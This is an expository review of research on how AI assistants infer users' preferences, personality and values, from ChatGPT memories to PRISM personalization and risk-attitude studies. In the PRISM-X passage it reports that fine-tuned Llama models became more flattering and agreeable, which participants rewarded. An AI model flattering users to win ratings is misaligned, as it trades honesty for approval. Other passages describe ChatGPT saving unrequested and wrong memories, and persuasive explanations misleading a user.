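Statements that claim less are more likely to be accurate. The paper notes that "[Anon] is using their computer" would be accurate but uninteresting. One statement participants marked correct was that the user is aware of the risks of investing, including the possible loss of money, which is true of most adults. One participant recommended the profiles as a replacement for zodiac signs. People readily accept vague descriptions as portraits of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. A stricter test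 would also show each person's statements to strangers and count how many accepted them as true of themselves.

Some errors came from treating the contents of an inbox as evidence of what its owner wanted. One participant found statements in their profile that came from a phishing email and had been assigned fairly high confidence. An inbox includes spam that its owner didn't choose to receive, and treating it as evidence also lets strangers change someone's profile by sending an email.

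### What ChatGPT remembered

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the profiles built by a commercial product, ChatGPT. Eighty users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their chat histories under EU data protection law and donated them to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory entries on 65 of these users, roughly one for every eleven messages in the conversations where it saved any.

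Only 84 of these entries (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without an explicit request. A search for set phrases can miss indirect requests, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as a wish, belief, intention or emotion. Of these, 73% concerned desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, so about 38% of all entries recorded something the user supposedly wanted. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the entries and agreed with two of the researchers on 93% of a sample they checked by hand.

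Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories. On average, only 47% of the words appeared in the message that triggered the memory.

Counting the words a profile entry shares with the user's message can't distinguish the entry from its opposite. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The entry "User hates Nirvana" would have shared just as many words with the request. Once a profile contains other entries that begin "User likes", those words count as grounded too.

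The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported (including the Nirvana entry) and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were too low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o didn't see.

But an entry can be well supported by the text and still be wrong about the person. The user may well like Nirvana, but they may instead be making a playlist for a brother's birthday, or be tired of Nirvana and want something similar. Another user asked ChatGPT to give somebody a more interesting occupation than travel writer and photographer, apparently for a story, and ChatGPT saved the new occupation, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, as a memory. Even direct statements may reveal little about what someone wants. For example, GPT-4o gave its highest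 rating to an entry about a user who had changed the powers of the Senate "in their model".

Checking whether an entry is true requires asking the user. Shaikh and colleagues did this, but Dash and colleagues compared entries only with text, so their 84% isn't an accuracy rate and can't be compared with the 76% from the email study.

Errors can also become harder to spot over time. The general user model keeps the observations behind each statement, so it can use them when it later rewrites the statement. If an assistant retrieves only the words "User likes Nirvana", nothing shows that the statement came from a single request for other bands.

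OpenAI can change what ChatGPT saves, so these percentages from the donated conversations may not apply to the current product. When Dash and colleagues last consulted OpenAI's help page, in January 2026, OpenAI still told users there that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask".

### Personality traits from chat logs

Researchers have also tried to infer personality from conversations. Personality traits are not preferences or values, but psychologists have standard questionnaires for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability), so inferences about these traits are easier to check than an inference such as "User likes Nirvana".

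Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained a fairly small language model to sort users into three groups for each personality trait. A Euronews article about the research, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), reports accuracy of up to 61%. The model did particularly well on agreeableness and emotional stability but poorly on conscientiousness. Longer chat histories gave better results.

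An accuracy of 61% should be compared with the base rate, the share of people in the most common group. If the three groups are the same size, guessing is right 33% of the time. If 55% of people are in the middle group, always guessing "middle" is right 55% of the time, and the model is only six percentage points better.

Cögendez and colleagues claim only that the model did better than chance "in multiple cases". Their leading example is extraversion, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline on chats about relationships and personal reflection. This improvement is relative, so accuracy would be 48% if the baseline were 33%, or 58% if it were 40%.

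Other research also suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the topic of conversation. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared chatbots with different instructions. When the chatbot tried to draw out the user's personality, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with the user's questionnaire scores. The correlation fell to 0.22 in more natural conversation and to 0.12 when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary assistant. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a job interview system, developed with over 3 million transcripts, that averaged 0.37.

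One way to compare these results is to ask how often each estimate would place someone on the correct side of the average. If scores follow bell curves, the answers are roughly:

| Conversation | Average correlation | People on the correct side of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot draws out the user's personality | 0.44 | 65% |
| Job interview | 0.37 | 62% |
| More natural conversation with a chatbot | 0.22 | 57% |
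| Ordinary assistant | 0.12 | 54% |

A short exchange with an ordinary assistant reveals very little about a person. For example, a request to fix a spreadsheet formula contains few clues about how sociable someone is.

Personal conversation doesn't guarantee good results either. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models 555 interviews in which people discussed recent emotional and social experiences. The models had no special training for the task, and Zhu and colleagues emphasize that the models' ability was limited. Some disagreement between a model's inferences and a questionnaire is inevitable, since people don't always answer the same way when they retake it.

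### Values from a month of conversation

Values are closer than personality traits to what an assistant would need to know. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a bot called Day. On average, each participant sent 159 messages over 24 days. Day's instructions were to be a curious friend, and they didn't mention values.

Each participant also completed Schwartz's questionnaire on values. It has 57 descriptions of a person, three for each of 19 values, and participants rate how much each one is like them from 1 to 6. A language model then read the chats and completed the questionnaire on each participant's behalf, giving a reason for each answer. Participants examined the results in a two-hour session. At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI systems can understand human values.

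The model's answers matched the participants' own answers exactly only 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Random answers would match exactly 17% of the time and be within one point a third to half of the time.

A close match can contain no information about the individual. The model was within one point 75% of the time on the freedom to develop one's own ideas, but weighted kappa was only 0.01. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. This can happen when nearly everyone rates a value highly, because a model that gives everyone a high score will usually be close without distinguishing between people. The best kappa for any value was 0.48, for humility.

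Participants also compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the one from their own questionnaire, and five preferred the model's. So at least eight of the 13 people who said AI can understand human values preferred the questionnaire's chart. The question they answered was about AI in general, so their agreement doesn't measure how often this model was right about them.

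A fluent explanation can be convincing even when the evidence is poor. One participant had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 because he had never brought the subject up with Day. After reading this explanation, he decided the model was right and that he just didn't think about the subject. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have been persuaded to disown a value he holds. Yun and colleagues regard this as a clear example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The model had treated his silence as evidence of indifference, but people often don't mention things they care about in casual conversation.

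The questionnaire is an imperfect standard. One participant realized from the model's answers that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Korean respondents like her tend to choose the middle of the scale, and that the model's more opinionated answers suited her better. So when people change their minds after reading an explanation, they may be correcting a mistake in their own answers or introducing a new one.

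In another part of the session, participants rated how much AI-written answers to questions about wealth, community and personal matters sounded like them. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.8 to 5.0 out of 6. Answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores did almost as well, at 4.5 to 4.9. Answers based on an invented person with random values still averaged 3.4 to 3.7, partly because some participants found them nice or general enough to fit anyone. This is the Barnum effect again, and it makes "sounds like me" ratings a weak test of whether a model has inferred someone's values correctly.

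### Turning a description into numbers

A profile may contain the sentence "User likes quiet hotels", but a booking assistant also has to estimate how much extra the user would pay for quiet. Some systems ask a language model for such estimates and fit a utility function to the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the answers agree with each other.

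One study gave language models a description of a person's preferences and asked them two kinds of question. The first asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The second listed prices for two items and asked how much one price would have to change before the person was indifferent between the items.

Suppose a model's answers are that a user would pay at most $200 for room A and $260 for room B. The hotel charges $150 for A and $180 for B. Booking A would leave the user $50 better off and booking B $80 better off, so B could cost another $30 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model's answer to the direct question is $10, no single utility function fits all three answers. (This assumes that the value of an offer is the value of the room minus its price, as Ford and colleagues do.)

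Direct comparisons can also contradict each other. Suppose a user would be indifferent between A and B if B cost $30 more than its listed price, and between B and C if C cost $20 more. The user should then be indifferent between A and C if C cost $50 more. Economists' tests for cycles check only the order of a person's preferences, but here the dollar amounts must also add up.

Ford and colleagues tested six language models on flights, apartments and hotels and found large, persistent inconsistencies in their answers, particularly between the two kinds of question. They repeated each question and compared average answers, allowing for variation between calls, so chance doesn't explain the result. With the same description of a user, a developer could get a different utility function, and perhaps a different booking, depending on which kind of answer they fit the function to.

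People's choices can conflict with the prices they give, as in the experiments with gambles, so a perfect imitation of a person might also fail the test. But the developer is using the answers to measure a single utility function, so a contradiction is a problem whatever its cause.

Passing the consistency test wouldn't show that a model understood the user. A model would be perfectly consistent if it assigned every room a value of $100 for every user and answered both kinds of question accordingly.

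### What people accept and correct

When Shaikh and colleagues showed the five Gumbo users statements from their profiles, the users readily accepted plain facts, such as where they worked or what they were researching. They had mixed reactions to statements about their feelings, priorities and abilities, even ones they marked as correct. One user felt validated by a statement that unread emails and notifications might be causing stress. Another found such statements judgemental, and a third wanted to hide any about ability, even true ones. In the email study, the system inferred from one person's delivery orders that they valued convenience and would pay for it. A participant said another statement was "not wrong per se" but felt strange to see in writing.

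Users can therefore have reasons to delete a true entry. If a developer counts every deletion as an error, the system will learn to avoid unwelcome statements as well as false ones.

In Yun and colleagues' study, participants often recognized the tone of an inference but rejected its strength or the evidence for it. One participant liked to ask the chatbot probing questions to see how it would react. The model rated his desire for power over other people 5 out of 6, but he had rated it 2. Another had described herself as "embarrassed to exist", so the model rated the importance she placed on never being shamed 6, with 95% confidence. She rated it 3, because she doesn't much care what other people think. A third laughed when the model cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't value wealth.

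Participants also noticed connections that the model had missed. One had talked about meditation and expected the model to infer that he cared about nature, but it gave him a 2 where he had rated himself 6. Another participant had rated nature 5 and also got a 2, but she thought the lower score had some merit because she cared about nature without doing much for it.

ChatGPT and Gumbo both let users edit and delete entries, but an unchanged entry may be one the user has never read. Two of the five Gumbo users sometimes forgot that it was recording their screens. To get more considered corrections, Yun and colleagues suggest asking for the user's own view before showing the model's, and presenting each inference with the messages behind it and reasons for and against it. If "User likes Nirvana" appeared next to the original request, the user could see at once what ChatGPT had assumed.

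## Choices, written instructions and questions compared

ChatGPT inferred that a user liked Nirvana from a request the user happened to make. A developer can also collect evidence deliberately, by recording a user's choices between known options, having her write instructions, or asking her questions. People leave things out of instructions, though these seem the most direct of the three. Ellis and Huang (2026) give an example in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, where a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book a ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it.

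### Thirteen gambles or one paragraph

Ellis and Huang compared choices with written instructions in a study of 267 American adults. Each subject made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for her. She could look back at her choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. She then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would compare them with an agent's predictions. Her bonus could depend on an agent's choices or on her own, so she had a reason to write clearly and choose honestly.

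Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, predicted the new choices from different kinds of information:

| Information about the subject | New choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 65% |
| Her written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Her 13 choices, analysed with a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

The economic model estimates how strongly each subject avoids risk and allows for logit noise. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from Claude's, so Claude seems to have used the choices about as well as economists usually do. The advantage of choices over prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. An advantage of three percentage points on 13 questions is about two extra correct predictions for every five people.

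Two choices, rather than all 13, were enough for Claude to match the prompts, if they were informative. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better or paid far more on average, raised accuracy only from 65% to 68%, because nearly everyone chooses the same way. Two choices between lotteries with similar average payouts did as well as the prompt, because cautious and adventurous people choose differently. So did two choices from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory.

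### Why the prompts fell short

The subjects' prompts averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546. Claude's prompts used words such as "expected" and "value" far more often, while the subjects favoured "highest" and "chance". Claude wrote its prompts from the same choices that the subjects could see while writing, and its prompts predicted about as well as the choices themselves. A written description can therefore contain most of the useful information in the choices, but the subjects' descriptions usually didn't. AI-written prompts aren't always better than people's. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model reached 71% accuracy with its own prompts, no better than with the subjects' prompts, and 74% with Claude's.

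Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. One question offered a choice between a smaller prize for certain and an 80% chance of a larger one. Another divided both chances by four, to 25% and 20%. Under standard theory, a person should choose the same prize both times, but people often choose the smaller prize when it is certain and the larger one when neither is. To explain this in a prompt, a subject would have to notice that certainty matters to her and write a separate rule for it. For subjects who showed no such reversals, prompts and choices predicted about equally well. Each additional reversal, up to four, was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for predictions from prompts and 2.6 points for predictions from choices.

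Subjects also decided whether an agent acting for them should use their choices or their prompt. Excluding ties, 56% picked the method that proved more accurate for them, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the method they expected to do better. Those who picked the prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse, and those who picked the choices greatly overestimated how much better the choices would do. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable because, with only 13 questions, one lucky prediction can decide which method does better. For the same reason, it is hard to know how many of the 28% of subjects for whom prompts did better would get the same result again.

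The two methods gave different predictions for a quarter of the new choices. Each choice was between two lotteries, so one method was right whenever they disagreed, and the three-point gap in accuracy implies that the predictions based on earlier choices were right in about 56% of these cases. When Claude had both kinds of information and they conflicted, it followed the prompt 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4. Claude therefore gave the prompts more weight than their accuracy justified, although a user may reasonably expect an assistant to follow her instructions even when it could predict her choices better by ignoring them.

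### What people say they want from a chatbot

Chatbot answers differ in far more ways than lotteries, which differ only in a few visible numbers. The best public data on people's preferences between chatbot answers come from PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In a survey, participants used sliders to rate how important it was to them that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on, and wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. Then they held several conversations, each of which began with up to four chatbots answering the same message. They scored every answer from 1 to 100 and rated the best one on seven of the qualities from the survey.

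Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these opening answers, scored by 1,396 people. They tested whether people who said they cared about a quality, such as safety, gave higher scores to answers that had more of it. The result depended on how the researchers measured the quality.

The researchers first measured the qualities by features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, or of numbers and capitalized words for factuality. Averaged over the seven qualities, people's stated priorities had no detectable effect on how much they rewarded these features. The researchers then measured each chatbot's qualities by what other participants thought of its answers. People who gave creativity a high priority scored a chatbot higher if others had found it creative, and the same was true on average across the seven qualities.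 The pattern disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, so it wasn't just a general liking for good chatbots.

The text features were mostly poor measures of what readers perceived. Cautionary phrases had almost no relation to how safe an answer seemed, while longer answers seemed more factual. A reader who wants facts responds to how factual an answer seems to her, not to how many numbers it contains. But other participants' opinions are also averaged over many people, so they are less noisy than a feature of a single text. Chen and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the difference.

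The survey didn't ask about length, which had the strongest association with scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, after adjustment for its other features. Participants' relative priorities on the sliders didn't predict how much they cared about length, but their comments did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers rewarded it more. This supports asking people about specific features, although the software that searched the comments missed most indirect requests.

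### What personal information added

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a participant would score higher. A pooled model, fitted to other participants, was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added different kinds of information about the individual:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Add age, sex and other background facts, with experience of chatbots | −0.55 |
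| Add slider ratings, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Add requests and complaints from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's liking for particular chatbots | +0.13 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

For every thousand pairs, the best personal information would correct about one prediction, while the better pooled model would correct about eleven. About a third of the better model's gain came from training it directly on pairs of answers instead of separate scores. The rest came from gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can learn, for example, that length matters more for some requests than for others.

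People could still have different preferences despite the small gains. The estimated effect of length varied enough between people that, if it follows a bell curve, about one person in eleven would give longer answers lower scores, other features being equal. But participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to identify those people. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations with real, stable differences of the estimated size produced correlations nearly as low, so more data per person might reveal individual preferences.

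### Returning to the same people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 of the PRISM participants again in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% of participants agreed that what they had originally written about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited their statement when given the chance, though usually slightly. The 92% figure probably overstates how stable these preferences were, because agreeing with one's earlier statement is much easier than producing it again.

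Each participant then talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary model, and the second had extra training on the ratings of all the PRISM participants. The third, the personalized version, had similar training but also learned a short numerical code for each person from that person's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the user, containing either background facts alone or those facts plus a summary of the user's past conversations and preferences.

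| Chatbot | Share of trials in which its first answer was the favourite | Later rating, compared with ordinary Llama (100-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Llama with a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Llama trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Llama trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Three quarters of the personalized model's advantage over ordinary Llama therefore did not come from personalization. The personal code added about 1.5 points, and participants said they would pay about 10 cents a week more for it.

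Llama gave shorter answers when it had a written description of the user, and every extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Most of the penalty for written descriptions disappeared after adjustment for length, so the descriptions may have been accurate but led Llama to write answers that were too short for people's taste. The personalized model kept an advantage over ordinary Llama after the same adjustment. But both models with extra training were also more flattering and more inclined to agree with the user, which participants rewarded, so a higher rating doesn't always mean that a model has learned more about the user.

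Participants also found it more acceptable for an AI to learn about them from their explicit judgements or statements than to infer their preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, they rated the explicit methods 74 on average and the inferential ones 53.

### A larger gain in literary taste?

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) seem to have found a much larger benefit from personal data. Sixty people completed a survey about their reading, then chose the text they preferred from each of 100 pairs of short literary texts. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 75.8% of the others correctly, and one trained on 15 reached about 70%. A model trained instead on the majority choice of the three readers who judged each pair reached 67.7%.

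The model that scored 67.7% was predicting majority choices, not an individual reader's, so the difference between 67.7% and 75.8% doesn't measure the benefit of personalization. Measuring that would require using both models to predict the same reader's choices.

The 75.8% is also probably too high. The researchers tested each model after every one of ten rounds of training and reported the best result. Each test for an individual reader had only ten pairs. A model that guessed at random in ten independent rounds would have an average best score of about 74%. Successive rounds of training make similar predictions, so the real exaggeration must be smaller, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much smaller. The majority-choice model was tested on about 200 pairs at a time, so luck could raise its best score much less.

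Tastes clearly did differ, since readers of the same texts agreed only slightly more than chance. Simple statistical models of a reader's choices, which didn't involve picking the best round, also beat language models that saw only five of those choices. The survey answers about reading habits and tastes contained some relevant information, but adding them to a model of the reader's own choices didn't reliably improve it.

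### Why the gains differ so much

Personal information improved accuracy by nine percentage points for lotteries and by almost nothing for chatbot answers, partly because the tasks differ. A person's attitude to risk helps predict nearly every choice between lotteries, and 13 well-designed choices reveal a good deal about it. In PRISM, people wrote about whatever they liked, and a preference for long answers about politics may not apply to recipes. The PRISM researchers also told the chatbots to keep their answers under 50 words, which left less room for differing preferences about length.

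The baselines differ too. Ellis and Huang measured their nine-point gain against a language model that knew nothing about the subject, not against a model fitted to other people's choices. If always predicting the more popular lottery were right 70% of the time, knowing the subject's choices would add only four points. This doesn't affect the comparison between choices and prompts, because both methods started from the same baseline.

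Comparing a personalized assistant with a weak baseline can make personalization look more effective than it is. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated people and then adapted it to each user through simple feedback. They report better results than with an untuned model, including in a study with 34 real people. But the training on simulated people could have produced this improvement even if the assistant learned nothing useful about each user.

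### Choosing which question to ask

If six conversations reveal too little, a system can ask for what it needs. A good question is one whose possible answers would lead to different predictions. Suppose half of an assistant's users want short replies and half want long ones, and the assistant can ask a new user one of three questions:

| Question | "Yes" among users who want short replies | "Yes" among users who want long replies | Expected information about length |
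| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should replies be polite? | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
| Do you use British spelling? | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Do you usually answer on your phone? | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |

The last column measures how much the answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty. If p is the probability that the user wants short replies, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

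Before any question, p is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1 bit. After the question about phones, the assistant is 80% sure of one answer or the other, and the uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so the question reduces it by 0.28 bits. The assistant would learn something new about the user from the spelling question, but nothing about the length she wants.

*VISTA* (2026) describes a system that applies this idea to surveys. After each answer, it estimates how much every remaining question would reveal about the responses it needs to predict, and asks the most informative one. It stops when the best remaining question would reveal less than a set fraction of what the best question would have revealed at the start, so some people answer more questions than others.

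More information doesn't always lead to a better decision. Suppose the user says she usually answers on her phone, and the assistant has another question that separates the two groups equally well. The answer would add 0.18 bits on average. A "yes" would raise the probability that she wants short replies from 80% to 94%, and a "no" would lower it to 50%. But the assistant's chance of guessing correctly would still average 80%, because neither answer would give it a reason to switch to long replies. The question is worth asking only if the assistant can act differently when it is unsure, for instance by offering both lengths, or can ask more questions afterwards. Each question also takes the user some effort, and *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models her benefit as depending on how many questions she answers and how closely the result matches what she wanted.

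Language models can write their own questions instead of picking them from a list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with GPT-4 and 388 people. Participants spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, labelling examples or writing a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. Its questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Its yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three subjects, though the study was too small to confirm this for the question about stealing bread.

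Predictions based on the paragraphs about email addresses were slightly less accurate than predictions made with no information. The difference may have been chance, but some people had also written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer models might do better with both the questions and the paragraphs.

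Developers have since started to train models to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete user profile, generate questions about it, and remove the answers one at a time. The model learns to reverse this process by asking for what is missing. They report that its questions improved significantly.

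### What questions do to the person answering

Answering questions can also change how carefully people check the result. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions before answering. Each person received three answers, two of which broke one of the task's requirements. For example, if a user needed a lock installed within a week and said she preferred to install it herself, the assistant would recommend one she could install herself but that took two weeks to arrive.

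| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant used people's replies to fit its answers to their preferences, while for the other group it picked between the same options at random. But acceptance rose almost as much for faulty answers as for correct ones. People were more likely to accept a faulty answer when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%), perhaps because being asked about that part convinced them that the assistant understood it. A developer who judged clarifying questions by how often users accept the result would count many of these faulty answers as successes.

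## Whether preferences in one area of life predict those in another

Marta's assistant wrongly expected her preference for short email drafts to carry over to insurance and holiday reading. Psychologists and economists have tested whether real people's preferences carry over between domains, mostly by studying attitudes to risk. In standard economic theory, a person has one utility function for wealth, so she should be as wary of risk in her pension as in her health insurance. Many psychologists and behavioural economists have argued instead that a person's decisions in different domains have little in common.

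### Students and five kinds of risk

In *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) asked 560 psychology students to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to do risky things. The final questionnaire had ten questions in each of five domains: money (co-signing a friend's car loan), health and safety (driving home after three drinks), recreation (bungee jumping), ethics (cheating on an exam) and social life (speaking one's mind about an unpopular issue).

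A month later, 121 of the students answered the questions again. Weber and colleagues called a student risk-averse in a domain if she scored more than one standard deviation below the average, and risk-seeking if she scored more than one above it. Of the 116 students they classified, none were risk-averse in all five domains and only four were risk-seeking in all five. The researchers concluded that attitudes to risk depend heavily on the domain.

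This is a demanding test of consistency because only about one student in seven counted as risk-averse in any given domain, so even a generally cautious person could easily miss the cut-off in one of the five. Only two of the 116 were risk-averse in one domain and risk-seeking in another. In the first survey, the correlations between domains averaged 0.44, so students who took more risks than their peers in one domain tended to do so in the others. The highest correlation was 0.67, between health and ethics, partly because students seem to have treated the two ethics questions about illegal drugs and drunk driving as health questions.

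The correlations were weaker in a revised survey of 357 other students, averaging 0.26. This version separated investing from gambling, which had a correlation of only 0.33, so a profile entry such as "comfortable with financial risk" would combine two attitudes that often differ. Willingness to gamble was more closely related to willingness to cheat or steal (0.56) than to investing, while investing had almost no relation to risks with health (0.04). Social risk-taking had little relation to anything else, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.13.

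### How measurement error hides consistency

The inconsistency of people's answers also makes their attitudes in two domains look less related than they are. If the errors in two measurements are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. Suppose caution with money and caution with health have a true correlation of 0.8, and the questionnaires measuring them have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.44. A researcher who treated 0.44 as the true correlation would greatly underestimate how closely the two attitudes are related.

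The formula also works in reverse. The month-long retest by Weber and colleagues gives a reliability for each domain, which makes it possible to correct the correlations from their first survey:

| Domains | Observed correlation | Reliabilities | Corrected correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health and ethics | 0.67 | 0.75 and 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Money and social life | 0.36 | 0.44 and 0.58 | 0.71 |
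| Recreation and health | 0.47 | 0.80 and 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Health and social life | 0.31 | 0.75 and 0.58 | 0.47 |

Across all ten pairs of domains, the correction raises the average from 0.44 to 0.68. If these figures are right, willingness to take risks is a fairly general trait.

The corrected figures are probably too high, because the students answered all the questions in one sitting and the errors weren't independent. Someone who likes the top end of a scale will use it in every domain, and someone who wants to look respectable will use the bottom end for both cheating and drinking. In the retest, students who scored higher on a measure of wanting to make a good impression reported less willingness to take ethical risks (a correlation of −0.51) and health risks (−0.34). This tendency could produce a correlation of about 0.17 between the two domains even if they had nothing else in common.

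The correction also doesn't help a tool that has only a short, noisy record of a user's choices. The correction estimates how well one domain would predict another if both were measured perfectly. Until the tool has better data, the observed correlation limits how accurate its predictions can be.

### When people see different risks

A student who would bungee jump but wouldn't buy shares may have the same attitude to risk in both cases and simply believe that bungee jumping is safer. To test this, Weber and colleagues also asked the students how risky each activity was and how much they would gain from it. They then fitted an equation to each student's answers in each domain:

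willingness = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c.

If b is negative, the student dislikes risk as she perceives it. For 99 of the 116 students, b was clearly negative in at least one domain and clearly positive in none. Most of the students who said they would do risky things apparently thought the risks were small or the benefits large. Weber and colleagues cite similar research on entrepreneurs, who seem to differ from other managers in how optimistic they are about risks, not in how much they like risk.

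This kind of consistency is of little use for predicting individuals' preferences. Nearly everyone dislikes risk as they perceive it, and the students with the most negative b in one domain were not reliably the ones with the most negative b in another. Students' preferences may also have partly shaped the risk ratings that are meant to explain them. For example, someone who loves climbing may call it safe because she loves it. Students rated activities with greater benefits as less risky (an average correlation of −0.46), although in most real situations greater benefits come with greater risks.

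### The same order at a different level

*Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) used insurance records to examine households' choices of deductible for their car and home insurance. A deductible, or excess, is the part of a claim that the household pays itself. A policy with a lower deductible costs more, so the choice shows how much a household will pay to reduce its risk, given an estimate of how often it is likely to claim. Each choice fits a range of possible levels of risk aversion, and a household is consistent if the ranges from its different policies overlap.

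The data were inconsistent with the hypothesis that each household has one stable level of risk aversion. Many households seemed more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences*, reached a more favourable conclusion, but they were testing a weaker claim. They asked whether people who are more cautious than their peers in one domain are also more cautious than their peers in another. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose three households each face an expected loss of $100 on their car and another $100 on their home, and would pay at most the following amounts to avoid it:

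| Household | Car | Home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $110 | $150 |
| B | $120 | $180 |
| C | $140 | $240 |

No household is equally cautious in both domains, so a test of levels would reject stability for all three. But C is the most cautious in both and A the least, so their order is perfectly stable. An insurer that knew C's choice for her car could correctly guess that she would pay more than the others to protect her home, but would be wrong to guess that she would pay $140.

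A test of levels also depends on more assumptions. Barseghyan and colleagues assume that households know their true chance of making a claim and maximize expected utility. If people overestimate the chance of a burst pipe, they will pay more for home insurance and look more risk-averse about their homes than they are. If they all overestimate it by a similar amount, their ranking by risk aversion will stay the same. Rejecting equal levels can therefore mean either that households' preferences differ between domains or that the model of their beliefs is wrong.

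In later work, two of the same researchers started from the opposite assumption, that each household has the same risk preferences across three kinds of insurance (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016, *Inference under stability of risk preferences*). The paper uses a broader model that also allows for departures from expected utility, and estimates a range of possible preferences for each household. Assuming stability narrows those ranges, but it also means that the estimates can't be independent evidence that preferences are stable.

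### Six choices by 12,752 employees

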